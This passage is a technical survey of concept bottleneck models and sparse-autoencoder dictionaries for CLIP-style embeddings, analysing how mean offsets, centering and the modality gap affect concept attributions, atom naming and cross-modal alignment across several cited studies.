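The final classifier of a bottleneck usually adds a constant for each class. Machine-learning papers call this constant the bias, but here we call it the intercept, to keep it apart from the concept bias. With concept scores $s_j$, weights $w_{yj}$ and intercept $b_y$, the logit of class $y$ (its total before conversion to a probability) is

$$z_y=\sum_j w_{yj}s_j+b_y.$$

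Now let $m_j$ be the average score of concept $j$ over a reference set of images. When the score is a dot product, this offset is $\mu_I\cdot t_j$. Adding and subtracting it gives

$$z_y=\sum_j w_{yj}(s_j-m_j)+\Big(b_y+\sum_j w_{yj}m_j\Big).$$

The right-hand side is a classifier for centered scores, with the same weights and a new intercept. It gives the same logits as the raw classifier for every image and class, so the two always have the same accuracy. But their attributions differ. The usual attribution is weight times score, which is $w_{yj}s_j$ for the raw classifier and $w_{yj}(s_j-m_j)$ for the centered one.

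Suppose a model recognises boxers from two concepts, with these invented figures:

| | "short muzzle" | "fawn coat" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.22 | 0.27 | |
| Average score over the dataset | 0.20 | 0.26 | |
| Weight for "boxer" | 10 | 10 | |
| Raw attribution | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Centered attribution | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The fawn coat contributes most to the answer "boxer" in raw scores, but after centering, the short muzzle contributes twice as much as the coat. Centering also raises the intercept by $10\times0.20+10\times0.26=4.6$, which exactly offsets the lower sum of contributions, so the logit stays the same.

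Both lists describe the arithmetic correctly, but they compare the photograph with different baselines. The raw attribution uses an imaginary input on which every concept scores zero. No photograph comes close to that input, because CLIP gives even unrelated images and texts a cosine of about 0.15. The centered attribution uses the average photograph in the reference set, which is nearer to what people mean when they ask why this dog counts as a boxer. As with SpLiCE, the centered explanation depends on the choice of reference set.

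Offsets can also reverse the sign of an attribution. In one example from Oikarinen and colleagues, the absence of "a rosy breast" supports the answer "red-headed woodpecker". The concept's standardised score is negative because the raw score is below average, and its weight is also negative, so their product is positive. If the raw score were 0.18, the average 0.20 and the weight −10, the centred attribution would be +0.2, but the raw attribution would be −1.8, and the missing rosy breast would seem to count against the woodpecker.

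The choice of zero also affects interventions, in which users of a bottleneck model correct a concept score by hand and see whether the prediction changes. Oikarinen and colleagues changed the score of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 in a photograph that their model had classified as a poke bonnet, and the prediction changed to "strainer", the correct label. In standardised scores, 0 is the concept's average score across images. In the boxer example, setting the raw score of "fawn coat" to 0 would lower the logit by 2.7, but setting it to its average would lower the logit by only 0.1.

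All this applies to explanations of single images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mostly show the concept weights for each class, such as those of "flower", "thorns" and "red" for the class "rose". Subtracting offsets doesn't change those weights.

### When the intercept cannot absorb the offset

The proof above assumes fixed weights, but researchers normally train the classifier after choosing the scores, usually with a penalty on large weights. The published objectives of Post-hoc CBM and Label-free CBM penalise the weights but not the intercept. Subtracting the offsets then doesn't change the best weights, because the matching classifier for centered scores has the same weights and therefore the same penalty. If the penalty also covered the intercept, the extra 4.6 in the boxer example would be penalised too, and training could produce different weights and predictions.

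Standardising divides each score by its standard deviation after centering, which can break the equivalence even with a free intercept. To keep the logit unchanged, the classifier must multiply each score's weight by the same standard deviation. If "short muzzle" has a standard deviation of 0.02 and "fawn coat" one of 0.01, their weights of 10 become 0.2 and 0.1. The attributions stay at 0.2 and 0.1, as with centering alone, but the penalty on the weights is now smaller for "fawn coat", whose scores vary less. A sparse classifier may therefore select different concepts than it would with centering alone.

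LaBo's published prediction formula has no intercept. Suppose it gives "boxer" a weight of 0.7 for "short muzzle" and 0.3 for "fawn coat", and gives "Great Dane" the reverse. With the scores from the example, the raw totals are 0.235 for the boxer and 0.255 for the Great Dane. The centered totals are 0.017 and 0.013, so centering changes the prediction from Great Dane to boxer. Training on raw scores can adjust the weights to compensate, but only as far as the softmax allows.

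The offset also affects which concepts LaBo selects. For each phrase, Yang and colleagues average the raw scores over the images of each class, then divide each average by the sum of the averages for all classes. They prefer phrases with uneven shares. A large offset makes the shares more even, so the phrase looks less distinctive than it is. For example, a phrase with averages of 0.20 and 0.24 in two classes has shares of 45% and 55%. A phrase with averages of 0.10 and 0.14 has shares of 42% and 58%, so it ranks higher, although both phrases separate the classes by 0.04.

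*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed weights of each class with concept scores computed from a text about the class, so users can add classes without training a new classifier. Here too, an offset in the image's scores would add a different amount to each class's score, unless the model centers the image's scores or has a separate constant for every class.

Subtracting the text mean $\mu_T$ from the concept vectors, unlike subtracting $m_j$, lowers all of an image's scores by the same amount, $x\cdot\mu_T$. The logit of class $y$ then changes by that amount times the sum of the class's weights. Because $x\cdot\mu_T$ varies between images, an intercept cannot compensate for the change, though new weights sometimes can.

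### Rebuilding the image from concept texts

A bottleneck can fit concepts jointly, as SpLiCE does, instead of scoring them one by one. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes its concept scores from a sparse decomposition of the image embedding rather than from image-text similarities. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to avoid training a classifier.

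The method starts from a bank of about five million noun phrases from image captions. It retrieves the 2,048 phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the image, then fits the image embedding as a weighted sum of their text embeddings, with a Lasso penalty on the weights. It predicts the class whose name has the highest cosine similarity to this sum. The published equations include no centering, so a phrase with a high concept bias has an advantage in the retrieval step for every image.

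Classifying the reconstructions gave an average accuracy of 54.28% over 12 datasets, slightly above the 53.73% of ordinary zero-shot classification with the same CLIP model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the reconstructions do better than the image embeddings they approximate because summing text embeddings reduces the modality gap between the image and the class names. They report a distance of $1.74\times10^{-3}$ from image embeddings to class names, and $0.86\times10^{-3}$ from the reconstructions to class names.

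The ratio of these distances is about one half, but their scale is unexplained. Images and their captions are about 1.18 apart in CLIP, so these cannot be ordinary distances between single embeddings of length 1. We would also expect the distance to shrink whichever phrases the method chose. The average cosine in CLIP is about 0.51 between two texts and about 0.15 between an image and a text, so an arbitrary text is already closer to a class name than an image is. The smaller distance therefore doesn't confirm that the chosen phrases describe the image.

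It is also unclear whether the smaller gap raised accuracy. A shift that brings all images closer to all class names by the same amount does not change the predictions. The reconstruction may instead help by dropping parts of the embedding that have no match in the texts. On ImageNet, three of the five models tested gained between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points, but the two most accurate lost 0.5 and 0.8. Running the regression with and without centering would distinguish between the two explanations.

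Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how well the top ten concepts fit the images, using cosine similarity from SigLIP, another image-text model. Their method scored 0.631, and three trained bottlenecks scored between 0.542 and 0.571. This measure ranks concepts by raw image-text scores, so it favors a method that uses such scores to select phrases from a very large bank.

Comparing the concepts with human labels avoids that problem. On bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, the concept accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.6% for a bottleneck trained on those annotations and 45.6% for another CLIP-based one. So the selected concepts carry information about the birds, but they are less reliable than concepts learned from labels.

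Individual weights remain hard to interpret. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the largest weight was negative and was for "maltese dog terrier". This weight may mean that the dog is not a Maltese, or it may only help to cancel the text mean, as with the neuron descriptions in the previous section.

### Correcting the concept vector in Hide and Seek

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, avoid the bottleneck and measure directly how a model reacts when a concept disappears from the picture. To find out how much a classifier relies on smiling when it predicts "male", the method works as follows:

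1. Embed a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" with SigLIP and correct the resulting vector.
2. Retrieve the 50 images with the highest cosine to the corrected vector.
3. In each image, find the patches that match the vector best and hide them, for instance by blurring.
4. Record how far the predicted probability falls, and average the result over the images.

The correction subtracts the text mean, estimated from a large set of unrelated words. This removes $x'\cdot\mu_T$, the only unwanted term that can change the order of images for one concept, so the image embeddings don't need correcting here.

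A second step, Löwdin orthogonalisation, makes the vectors of all the concepts perpendicular to one another, so that "bald" and "male" no longer overlap. Tokas and colleagues tested both steps with four encoders. They measured the rank correlation between the method's attributions and reference values, which they obtained by blacking out annotated regions. Each cell gives the correlation without and then with subtraction of the text mean:

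| Images | Encoder | Without orthogonalisation | With orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SigLIP | 0.525 → 0.526 | 0.613 → 0.615 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.409 → 0.371 | 0.257 → 0.237 |
| CelebA | OpenCLIP-H | 0.186 → 0.349 | 0.322 → 0.354 |
| CelebA | Perception | 0.544 → 0.573 | 0.544 → 0.498 |
| COCO-Stuff | SigLIP | 0.274 → 0.300 | 0.318 → 0.315 |
| COCO-Stuff | CLIP | 0.272 → 0.331 | 0.309 → 0.322 |
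| COCO-Stuff | OpenCLIP-H | 0.156 → 0.197 | 0.172 → 0.180 |
| COCO-Stuff | Perception | 0.192 → 0.245 | 0.226 → 0.223 |

Subtracting the text mean alone helped in seven of the eight cases, with an average gain of 0.04 across all eight. Combined with orthogonalisation, it helped in four and hurt in four, and the average change was close to zero. Tokas and colleagues conclude that neither step helps in every case.

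A plausible explanation for the difference between the two columns is that orthogonalisation already shrinks the component that all the concept vectors share, so little of the text mean is left to subtract. For example, if every pair of the 26 concept vectors used for CelebA had a cosine of 0.5, each vector would have a component of 0.72 along their common mean. After orthogonalisation, that component would be $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.20.

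Post-hoc CBMs, fitted to imitate the same classifiers, agreed much less with the reference values than Hide and Seek did, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.29 on CelebA against 0.42 to 0.62. The comparison favours Hide and Seek because it computes attributions by hiding regions, and the reference values come from a similar procedure. The modality offset is unlikely to have caused the CBMs' low correlations, because the attributions here are the classifier's weights, which do not depend on constant offsets.

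### Scores that follow the class instead of the concept

A centered score can still be wrong about the picture. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. For each concept, such as a bird's wing or an arch on a monument, they compared images of a class in which it was visible, images of the same class in which it was not, and images of another class that lacks it. The average scores, apparently cosines multiplied by 100, were:

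| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept had the higher average score. Random scores would give about 50%, so on the bird photographs CLIP did no better than chance. Each comparison is between groups of images, so the rate doesn't measure how often CLIP would rank a single pair of photographs incorrectly.

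The concept bias cannot explain this result. Let $\bar x_A$ be the average embedding of the images with the concept and $\bar x_B$ that of the images without it. The difference between their average scores is

$$\bar x_A\cdot t-\bar x_B\cdot t=(\bar x_A'-\bar x_B')\cdot\mu_T+(\bar x_A'-\bar x_B')\cdot t'.$$

The text direction is the same on both sides, so both terms with the image mean cancel. Subtracting each concept's average score would therefore not fix any of the failures. The term with the text mean could still contribute to them, and so could a mismatch between the text direction and the direction in which a visible wing changes an image embedding. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

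Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the failures to CLIP associating concepts with classes. Birds have wings, so CLIP gives a photograph of a bird a high score for "wing" whether or not one is visible. The averages fit this explanation well, since changing the class lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.4 points, while hiding the concept but keeping the class the same changed it by less than 0.2. To reduce the problem, the researchers split the score into contributions from attention heads and patches, as in the previous section, and try to keep only those from the object itself.

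### Leakage and random words

Class association makes a bottleneck accurate but its explanation misleading. If the score for "short muzzle" is high for every boxer, it helps the classifier recognize a boxer even when the dog is photographed from behind and its muzzle is hidden. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information about the class, or about other concepts, beyond what the named concept provides.

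Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. They take the information that a concept's predicted score gives about the class and subtract the information that a reference value for the same concept gives. They then divide the difference by the uncertainty about the class before any score is known. The result is the task leakage, which is set to zero if negative. A similar formula for pairs of concepts measures how much they reveal about each other beyond their true relation. Adding a constant to a score doesn't change its mutual information with anything, so the modality offset can't cause or hide leakage, and centering each concept's scores can't reduce it.

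In a test on news articles with pictures, a bottleneck model reached 98.1% accuracy, close to the 98.5% of a model without a bottleneck. The concepts it predicted less accurately leaked more information about the class, and concepts that leaked information about the class also tended to leak information about each other. Moreau and colleagues then added a penalty on task leakage and a more flexible final layer. They report that their method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy, concept detection and leakage than the methods they compared it with.

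The reference values limit what this measure can detect. For each picture, the researchers take the cosines between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of the concept texts, then add a similar score for the article's text. If CLIP scores "wing" by whether the picture shows a bird, the reference contains the same class information as the prediction. Subtracting the reference removes that information, so the measured leakage can be zero. Human annotations of what is visible would be a stricter reference.

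High accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts matter, for a reason that simple algebra makes clear. Let the rows of $T$ be the text directions of the concepts. The scores are $Tx$, and the classifier computes

$$W(Tx)+b=(WT)x+b.$$

If the text directions span the whole embedding space, we can choose $W$ to make $WT$ equal any matrix. In a 512-dimensional space, any 512 linearly independent text directions are enough, whatever the words mean. A bottleneck built from random words could then match any linear classifier on the image embeddings, but its explanation of "boxer" might give large weights to unrelated words such as "invoice" and "Tuesday".

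To test whether a model's accuracy depends on the meaning of its concepts, researchers can replace the concept list with the same number of random words, train with the same penalty and compare the accuracies. Only the difference can be credited to the concepts' meaning. This control is most informative when each class may use few concepts, because it generally takes many random words to build an arbitrary classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues limit each class to between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. Their ImageNet model, with 4,505 concepts, reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 74.35% for an equally sparse classifier on the original features.

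LaBo's results with little training data are better evidence that the words themselves help. With one training image per class, its average accuracy over 11 datasets was 63.35%, while a linear classifier on the image embeddings reached 51.69%. One image per class provides little information for choosing weights, so most of the advantage probably comes from GPT-3's phrases and from the initial weights, which link each phrase to the class it describes. With all the training data, LaBo was slightly worse than the linear classifier, at 85.72% against 87.38%.

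## Naming learned image features with text

A method that starts from a list of words can only find concepts on the list. Alternatively, a method can learn directions from the embeddings first and look for words afterwards. If it learns the directions from images alone, the modality gap cannot affect them, but it can still affect which words the method chooses to name them.

### From embeddings to named atoms

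A sparse autoencoder learns the directions. For an embedding $x$, a common version computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j .$$

The vectors $d_j$ are the atoms, and $z_j$ is the activation of atom $j$. The matrix $W$ has one row per atom, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the atoms until $\hat x$ is close to $x$ for most embeddings. A typical dictionary for CLIP has 4,096 atoms, about 20 of which are active for any one photograph.

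*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) builds a concept bottleneck model from such atoms. It names each atom after the nearest text in a vocabulary, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the atoms' activations.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* gives a theoretical argument for learning concept directions. If every weighted combination of the vocabulary's text directions misses the true concepts by at least $\delta$, the reconstruction error is at least $\delta$ times a factor that depends on how strongly the images express those concepts. However, a vocabulary as large as SpLiCE's probably spans the whole embedding space, which makes $\delta$ zero and the bound trivial. SpLiCE is limited instead by its restriction to a few words and nonnegative weights.

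### Why the nearest text can be the wrong name

The name of an atom $d$ of length 1 is the text $t$ with the highest dot product $d\cdot t$. Splitting the text into its mean and remainder gives

$$d\cdot t=d\cdot\mu_T+d\cdot t'.$$

The term $d\cdot\mu_T$ is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which name is chosen. The image mean may affect the choice if the atom contains a multiple of it, $a\,\mu_I$. Then $d\cdot t'$ contains $a\,\mu_I\cdot t'$, which is the same concept bias as before, and words such as "flickr" would have an advantage. Training the autoencoder on images alone reduces this risk, because the constant $b$ can absorb the image mean. If it trains on images and texts together, a single constant cannot absorb both means.

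The search also returns a name for every atom, even when the atom represents a visual property that the vocabulary lacks. Accepting only names whose cosine exceeds a threshold doesn't reliably filter out poor names, because $d\cdot\mu_T$ differs from atom to atom. Suppose one atom has $d\cdot\mu_T=-0.08$ and its best name adds 0.26, while another has $d\cdot\mu_T=0.10$ and its best name adds 0.12. The cosines are 0.18 and 0.22, so a threshold of 0.20 rejects the better name and accepts the worse one.

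It is also hard to know what counts as a high cosine between an atom and a text. Cosines between texts are no guide, because in CLIP even unrelated texts usually have a higher cosine than a photograph and its own caption. An atom's closest text can also have a positive cosine with it by chance. Among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given atom has a cosine of about 0.17 with it. Real text embeddings are not random directions, but researchers can find the corresponding figure for their vocabulary by applying the same naming method to random atoms.

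Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, give an example of a feature that is hard to describe from text. The images that activated it most showed various objects that were partly ocean blue. Among the captions that activated it most, two described snow or winter, one a red leather belt and one a drum on a white background. Someone who saw only the captions might name the feature "winter". Yan and colleagues conclude that such features represent visual similarities that are hard to put into words.

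### Measuring which modality uses an atom

To find such features, Yan and colleagues compute a modality dominance score. For each of $m$ image-caption pairs, they divide a feature's activation for the image by the sum of its activations for the image and the caption, then average the results:

$$R_j=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{z_j(x_i)}{z_j(x_i)+z_j(y_i)}.$$

A score near 1 means images activate the feature, and a score near 0 means texts do. Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, text-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal otherwise.

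They report that most features are cross-modal, but the classification nearly guarantees this result because it counts a feature as cross-modal if its score is within one standard deviation of the average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 68% of the features would count as cross-modal however wide the distribution was. If half of the features had a score of 0 and half a score of 1, the average and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, so all of the features would count as cross-modal, although none responded to both modalities.

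The ordering of the features is more informative than the three groups. Yan and colleagues used separate image and text models to measure how similar a feature's most activating samples are to one another, compared with random samples. With a sparse autoencoder, image-dominant features scored 0.135 higher than text-dominant ones on images, while text-dominant features scored 0.439 higher on texts. Each comparison uses samples from only one modality, so the modality gap cannot have produced these differences.

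### Autoencoders trained on four models

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings from COCO. The autoencoders use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest activations across a whole batch. The modality score is an atom's average activation for images divided by the sum of its average activations for images and for texts.

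In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. The pattern became much stronger when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each atom by its average activation, which they call its energy. Almost all of the energy belonged to atoms that fire for only one modality.

This is partly a result of the modality gap itself. In CLIP, each modality's mean accounts for about half of the squared length of that modality's embeddings, so atoms that represent the two means must be unimodal and high in energy. The unweighted scores are therefore better evidence of how the models represent individual concepts.

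Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained five autoencoders on SigLIP2 from different random starting points. When they matched the atoms of different runs as well as possible, the average similarity was only 0.16. But 512 of the 4,096 atoms in each dictionary had about 99% of the energy, and for these the similarity was 0.92. High-energy atoms tended to represent common concepts such as "red" or "two women", whereas rarer atoms represented things like yaks, so an atom with a more specific name is less likely to appear in another run.

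### How unimodal atoms can link images and text

An atom that fires only for images does not necessarily point along the modality gap. Papadimitriou and colleagues used the direction of each atom to sort embeddings into images and texts. For many atoms, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, this worked little better than chance, so their directions were nearly orthogonal to the difference between the modalities. These atoms can still fire for only one modality because the autoencoder keeps only the highest activations, which turns a small difference between images and texts into a large one.

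Suppose an atom's dot products with images and with texts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the image mean is one standard deviation higher. The best cut-off then correctly classifies 69% of embeddings as image or text. If the atom fires only when the dot product is at least three standard deviations above the image mean, it fires for 0.135% of images and 0.003% of texts, or about 43 times as often for images.

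To find out which atoms connect the modalities, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a bridge score for each pair of atoms. For atom $i$ in the image and atom $j$ in the caption, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i(x)\,z_j(y)\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over matched pairs. The score is high when both atoms are active for the same pairs and also point in similar directions. In one example, an image atom for surfboards had bridges to a whole group of text atoms with related descriptions.

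Apart from the constant $b$, the bridge scores of all pairs of atoms add up to the average dot product between a reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption. This total includes the large part that is the same for any image and any text, so a high bridge score does not prove that a pair of atoms helps the model tell the right caption from a wrong one.

### Two dictionaries for the same embeddings

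A simple model shows why an autoencoder might split a concept into an image atom and a text atom. Suppose every image is the image mean plus $L$ concept vectors, and its caption is the text mean plus the same $L$ vectors:

$$x=\mu_I+\sum_{k=1}^{L}s_k,\qquad y=\mu_T+\sum_{k=1}^{L}s_k .$$

A shared dictionary has one atom for each concept and one for each mean. A split dictionary has an image version $s_k+\mu_I/L$ and a text version $s_k+\mu_T/L$ of each concept, so it needs no atoms for the means. Both reconstruct every embedding exactly. For a total of $K$ concepts they compare as follows:

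| | Shared dictionary | Split dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in total | $K+2$ | $2K$ |
| Active atoms per embedding | $L+1$ | $L$ |
| Bimodal atoms | $K$ | 0 |

The split dictionary uses one fewer atom per embedding, so a preference for sparsity slightly favours it when the dictionary is large enough. The two versions of a concept also point in almost the same direction. With 20 equally strong concepts, orthogonal to one another and to the means, and with CLIP's approximate averages, the cosine between them is about 0.97. Such pairs would have high bridge scores even though no atom is bimodal. Both accounts can therefore fit the same embeddings, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them.

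### A penalty that favours shared atoms

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues address this ambiguity in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. They assume that a concept shared by both modalities has the same average energy in each, where energy now means the squared activation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_j^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\big[z_j^2\big].$$

The training loss does not impose this equation directly. For each matched pair, it compares the two lists of activations, called codes, and rewards a high cosine between them:

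$$\text{loss}=\text{reconstruction error}-\beta\cdot\text{average}\;\cos\big(z(x),z(y)\big),$$

with $\beta$ around $10^{-4}$. This is stricter than equal energy, which an atom could satisfy by responding to dogs in images and cars in captions. In the simple model above, with atoms of length 1, the codes of a matched pair have a cosine of 0 in the split dictionary and about 0.5 in the shared one. The penalty therefore favours the shared dictionary.

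Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the penalty on synthetic embeddings, for which they knew the true atoms. In one version, each shared concept had practically the same direction in both modalities, as the assumption requires. In the other, it had clearly different directions. They matched each learned atom with a true one and computed the average cosine between their activation patterns, which they call matching accuracy:

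| Synthetic data | Penalty | Distance from true atoms | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | no | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Assumption holds | yes | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Assumption fails | no | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Assumption fails | yes | 0.185 | 0.81 |

The penalty helped when the assumption held and did almost no harm when it failed, but 0.52 is still a modest match. When the assumption failed, the cosine between a concept's image and text directions was only 0.1 above the typical cosine of a matched pair. The test therefore leaves out the important case of two atoms that are distinct but nearly parallel, which the penalty might well merge.

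### What the penalised autoencoders found

For each of six models, Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a million embeddings from LAION, with and without the penalty. They counted an atom as unimodal if one modality contributed more than 95% of its energy.

With the penalty, most atoms were bimodal and had moderate energy, but a few unimodal atoms had very high energy. In one set of high-energy text-only atoms, the average cosine between atoms was 0.96, no two were ever active for the same embedding, and 46% of all embeddings activated one of them. Half of the embeddings were texts, so nearly every text activated exactly one of these atoms. In effect, they are slight variations on a single vector that serves as the text mean.

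Weaker unimodal atoms had more specific roles. Some image-only atoms responded to badly cropped pictures, and some text-only atoms responded to lists of names. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that unimodal atoms account for the gap, that removing them nearly closes it, and that bimodal atoms account for the alignment between images and texts.

Two measurements bear on the second claim. One divides the total bridge score of pairs with at least one bimodal atom by that of pairs with none. The other is the loss of recall after removing all unimodal atoms, where recall is the share of images and captions that find their partner first in a batch of 256. Each cell gives the value without and then with the penalty:

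| Model | Bridge ratio | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 → 4.23 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 → 4.09 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 → 16.02 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 → 16.58 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 → 2.18 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

A ratio of 1.48 means pairs of unimodal atoms still contribute about 40% of the total. Part of that share may be the constant similarity between any image and any text, so it doesn't refute the claim. Recall is the better test because it depends on distinguishing the right partner from the wrong ones. Measured by recall, bimodal atoms account for nearly all of the alignment in five models, but not in CLIP's ViT-B/32.

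### How far the penalty shapes the finding

Dhimoïla and colleagues present their result as a correction to Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found the information common to both modalities mainly in links between unimodal atoms. According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, shared atoms carry this information.

The penalty clearly influences the bridge ratio, because it encourages matched pairs to activate the same atoms and the ratio measures how much such atoms contribute. The ratio increased 13-fold for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and between 1.6-fold and 3.9-fold for the other models.

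The recall results depend much less on the penalty. Even without it, removing the unimodal atoms lowered recall by less than 0.04 in every model but one. The choice of autoencoder also matters. Dhimoïla and colleagues use matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over. On CLIP's ViT-B/32, removing the unimodal atoms lowered recall by 0.22 with this method without the penalty, by 0.12 with the penalty, and by only 0.05 with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. BatchTopK reconstructed the embeddings less well, explaining 78% of their variance, compared with 84% for the penalised autoencoder. With a dictionary eight times as large and 50 active atoms, BatchTopK had a bridge ratio of 2.71, compared with 2.69 for the penalised autoencoder.

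Papadimitriou and colleagues also used BatchTopK, so the penalty cannot be the whole reason for the disagreement. They trained on COCO instead of LAION and defined energy by the activation instead of its square. An atom that is three times as active for images as for texts has a modality score of 0.75 by their definition and 0.9 with squared activations. Squaring would therefore make Dhimoïla and colleagues find fewer bimodal atoms, but they found more, so the difference in definition can't explain the disagreement.

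The penalty also works only within a narrow range. On CLIP, it had almost no effect below $\beta=10^{-4}$, while above $10^{-3}$ some atoms became active for every input, which makes any two codes more alike whatever they represent. The penalty did not make the dictionaries more reproducible either, as the distance between dictionaries from different random starting points rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

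There is fairly strong evidence that a shared set of directions is enough to match images with captions. The evidence that CLIP represents each concept along one direction, rather than two nearly parallel ones, is weaker because the penalty favors a single direction. Researchers could test this without a dictionary by adding a frisbee to a photograph and the word "frisbee" to a caption, then comparing how the two embeddings change.

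Knowing whether an atom is bimodal or image-only helps in naming it. Captions that activate a bimodal atom can suggest a name without a comparison across the modality gap. An image-only atom has no such captions, so example images may describe it better than its nearest word.

### Testing for structure before naming

A name is of little use if the direction is an accident of the method. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, therefore test whether image embeddings prefer certain directions before they look for concepts. Random noise looks the same after any rotation, whereas a concept that is strong in a few images and absent from the rest stands out along one direction. Their test has four steps:

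1. Describe each image by its coordinates along the main directions of variation, leaving out the first, which mostly reflects the mean.
2. Compute a statistic that is high when most coordinates are near zero and a few are large.
3. Rotate the coordinates of each image by a different random rotation, which destroys any common direction but keeps the lengths, and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat the rotation many times and count how often the rotated data match or exceed the original value.

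Zhao and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and the highest value of Varimax, which measures how sparse the coordinates become under the best rotation. Both were far higher for ImageNet photographs than for the rotated data. The p-values were 0.62 and 0.81 for images of pure noise and 0.55 and 0.60 for random vectors, so the test correctly detected no structure in either.

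This shows that the image embeddings as a whole have preferred directions. It cannot confirm the name given to any one direction, because it doesn't test directions individually and involves no text.

Zhao and colleagues find the concepts by applying the best Varimax rotation to the main directions, which gives orthogonal concept directions. They then compute the dot product of every text embedding with each direction and assign the highest-scoring texts to it. As with the atoms of an autoencoder, the text mean cancels within each direction, but the image mean may not. Although the test leaves out the first direction of variation, the published steps of the decomposition do not, so the rotation can mix part of the image mean into the concepts and bring back the concept bias.

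The published examples include one good set of descriptions and one poor one. A hand-picked direction has photographs of butterflies on flowers, and all four of its descriptions mention a butterfly feeding. A randomly chosen direction has images that Zhao and colleagues describe as screws, but its descriptions mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. The images seem to share a long, thin shape, which none of the descriptions mentions.

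Broad categories did better in a test on the waterbird photographs. Zhao and colleagues looked for directions whose top descriptions shared a background but named different birds, and removed those directions from the embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 39.0% with the full reconstruction to 60.7%, so the names seem to have identified background directions correctly. But Zhao and colleagues didn't compare this with removing the same number of random directions, and Gandelsman and colleagues found that removing random attention heads from ViT-L/14 was enough to raise accuracy.

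## What subtracting the means corrects and what it leaves

Several of the explanation methods above subtract a mean. Papers call this removing the modality gap, but they also use that phrase for other operations that affect word scores differently. Full centering works best in most comparisons, but it shifts the two clouds of embeddings without changing their shapes.

### Four operations that remove the gap

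Sharma and Saxena compared four such operations. Three of them use the direction $v$ introduced earlier, along which the pooled embeddings vary most and which nearly coincides with the gap. Let $z$ be an image or text embedding, $\beta=z\cdot v$ its coordinate along $v$, $\bar\beta$ the average coordinate in its modality, $\mu$ the mean of its modality, and $\sigma$ rescaling to length 1. The last three columns give the average change in each task:

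| Operation | New embedding | Zero-shot accuracy (points) | Retrieval (points) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset | $z-\bar\beta v$ | −2.06 | −6.9 | +0.132 |
| Delete the direction | $z-\beta v$ | −2.13 | −7.1 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale | $\sigma(z-\beta v)$ | −9.14 | −14.3 | +0.122 |
| Full centering | $\sigma(z-\mu)$ | +2.47 | −1.4 | +0.169 |

Retrieval means finding the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, among candidates from the other modality. In mixed retrieval, images and texts are ranked in one list, and NDCG scores the top ten results from 0 to 1. All four operations improve mixed retrieval because the gap otherwise determines the order. In a larger test of mixed retrieval, the original embeddings scored 0.0002 because nearly every item of the query's own modality ranked above the query's true match. Deleting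 $v$ raised the score to 0.216, while deleting the second direction of variation raised it only to 0.001.

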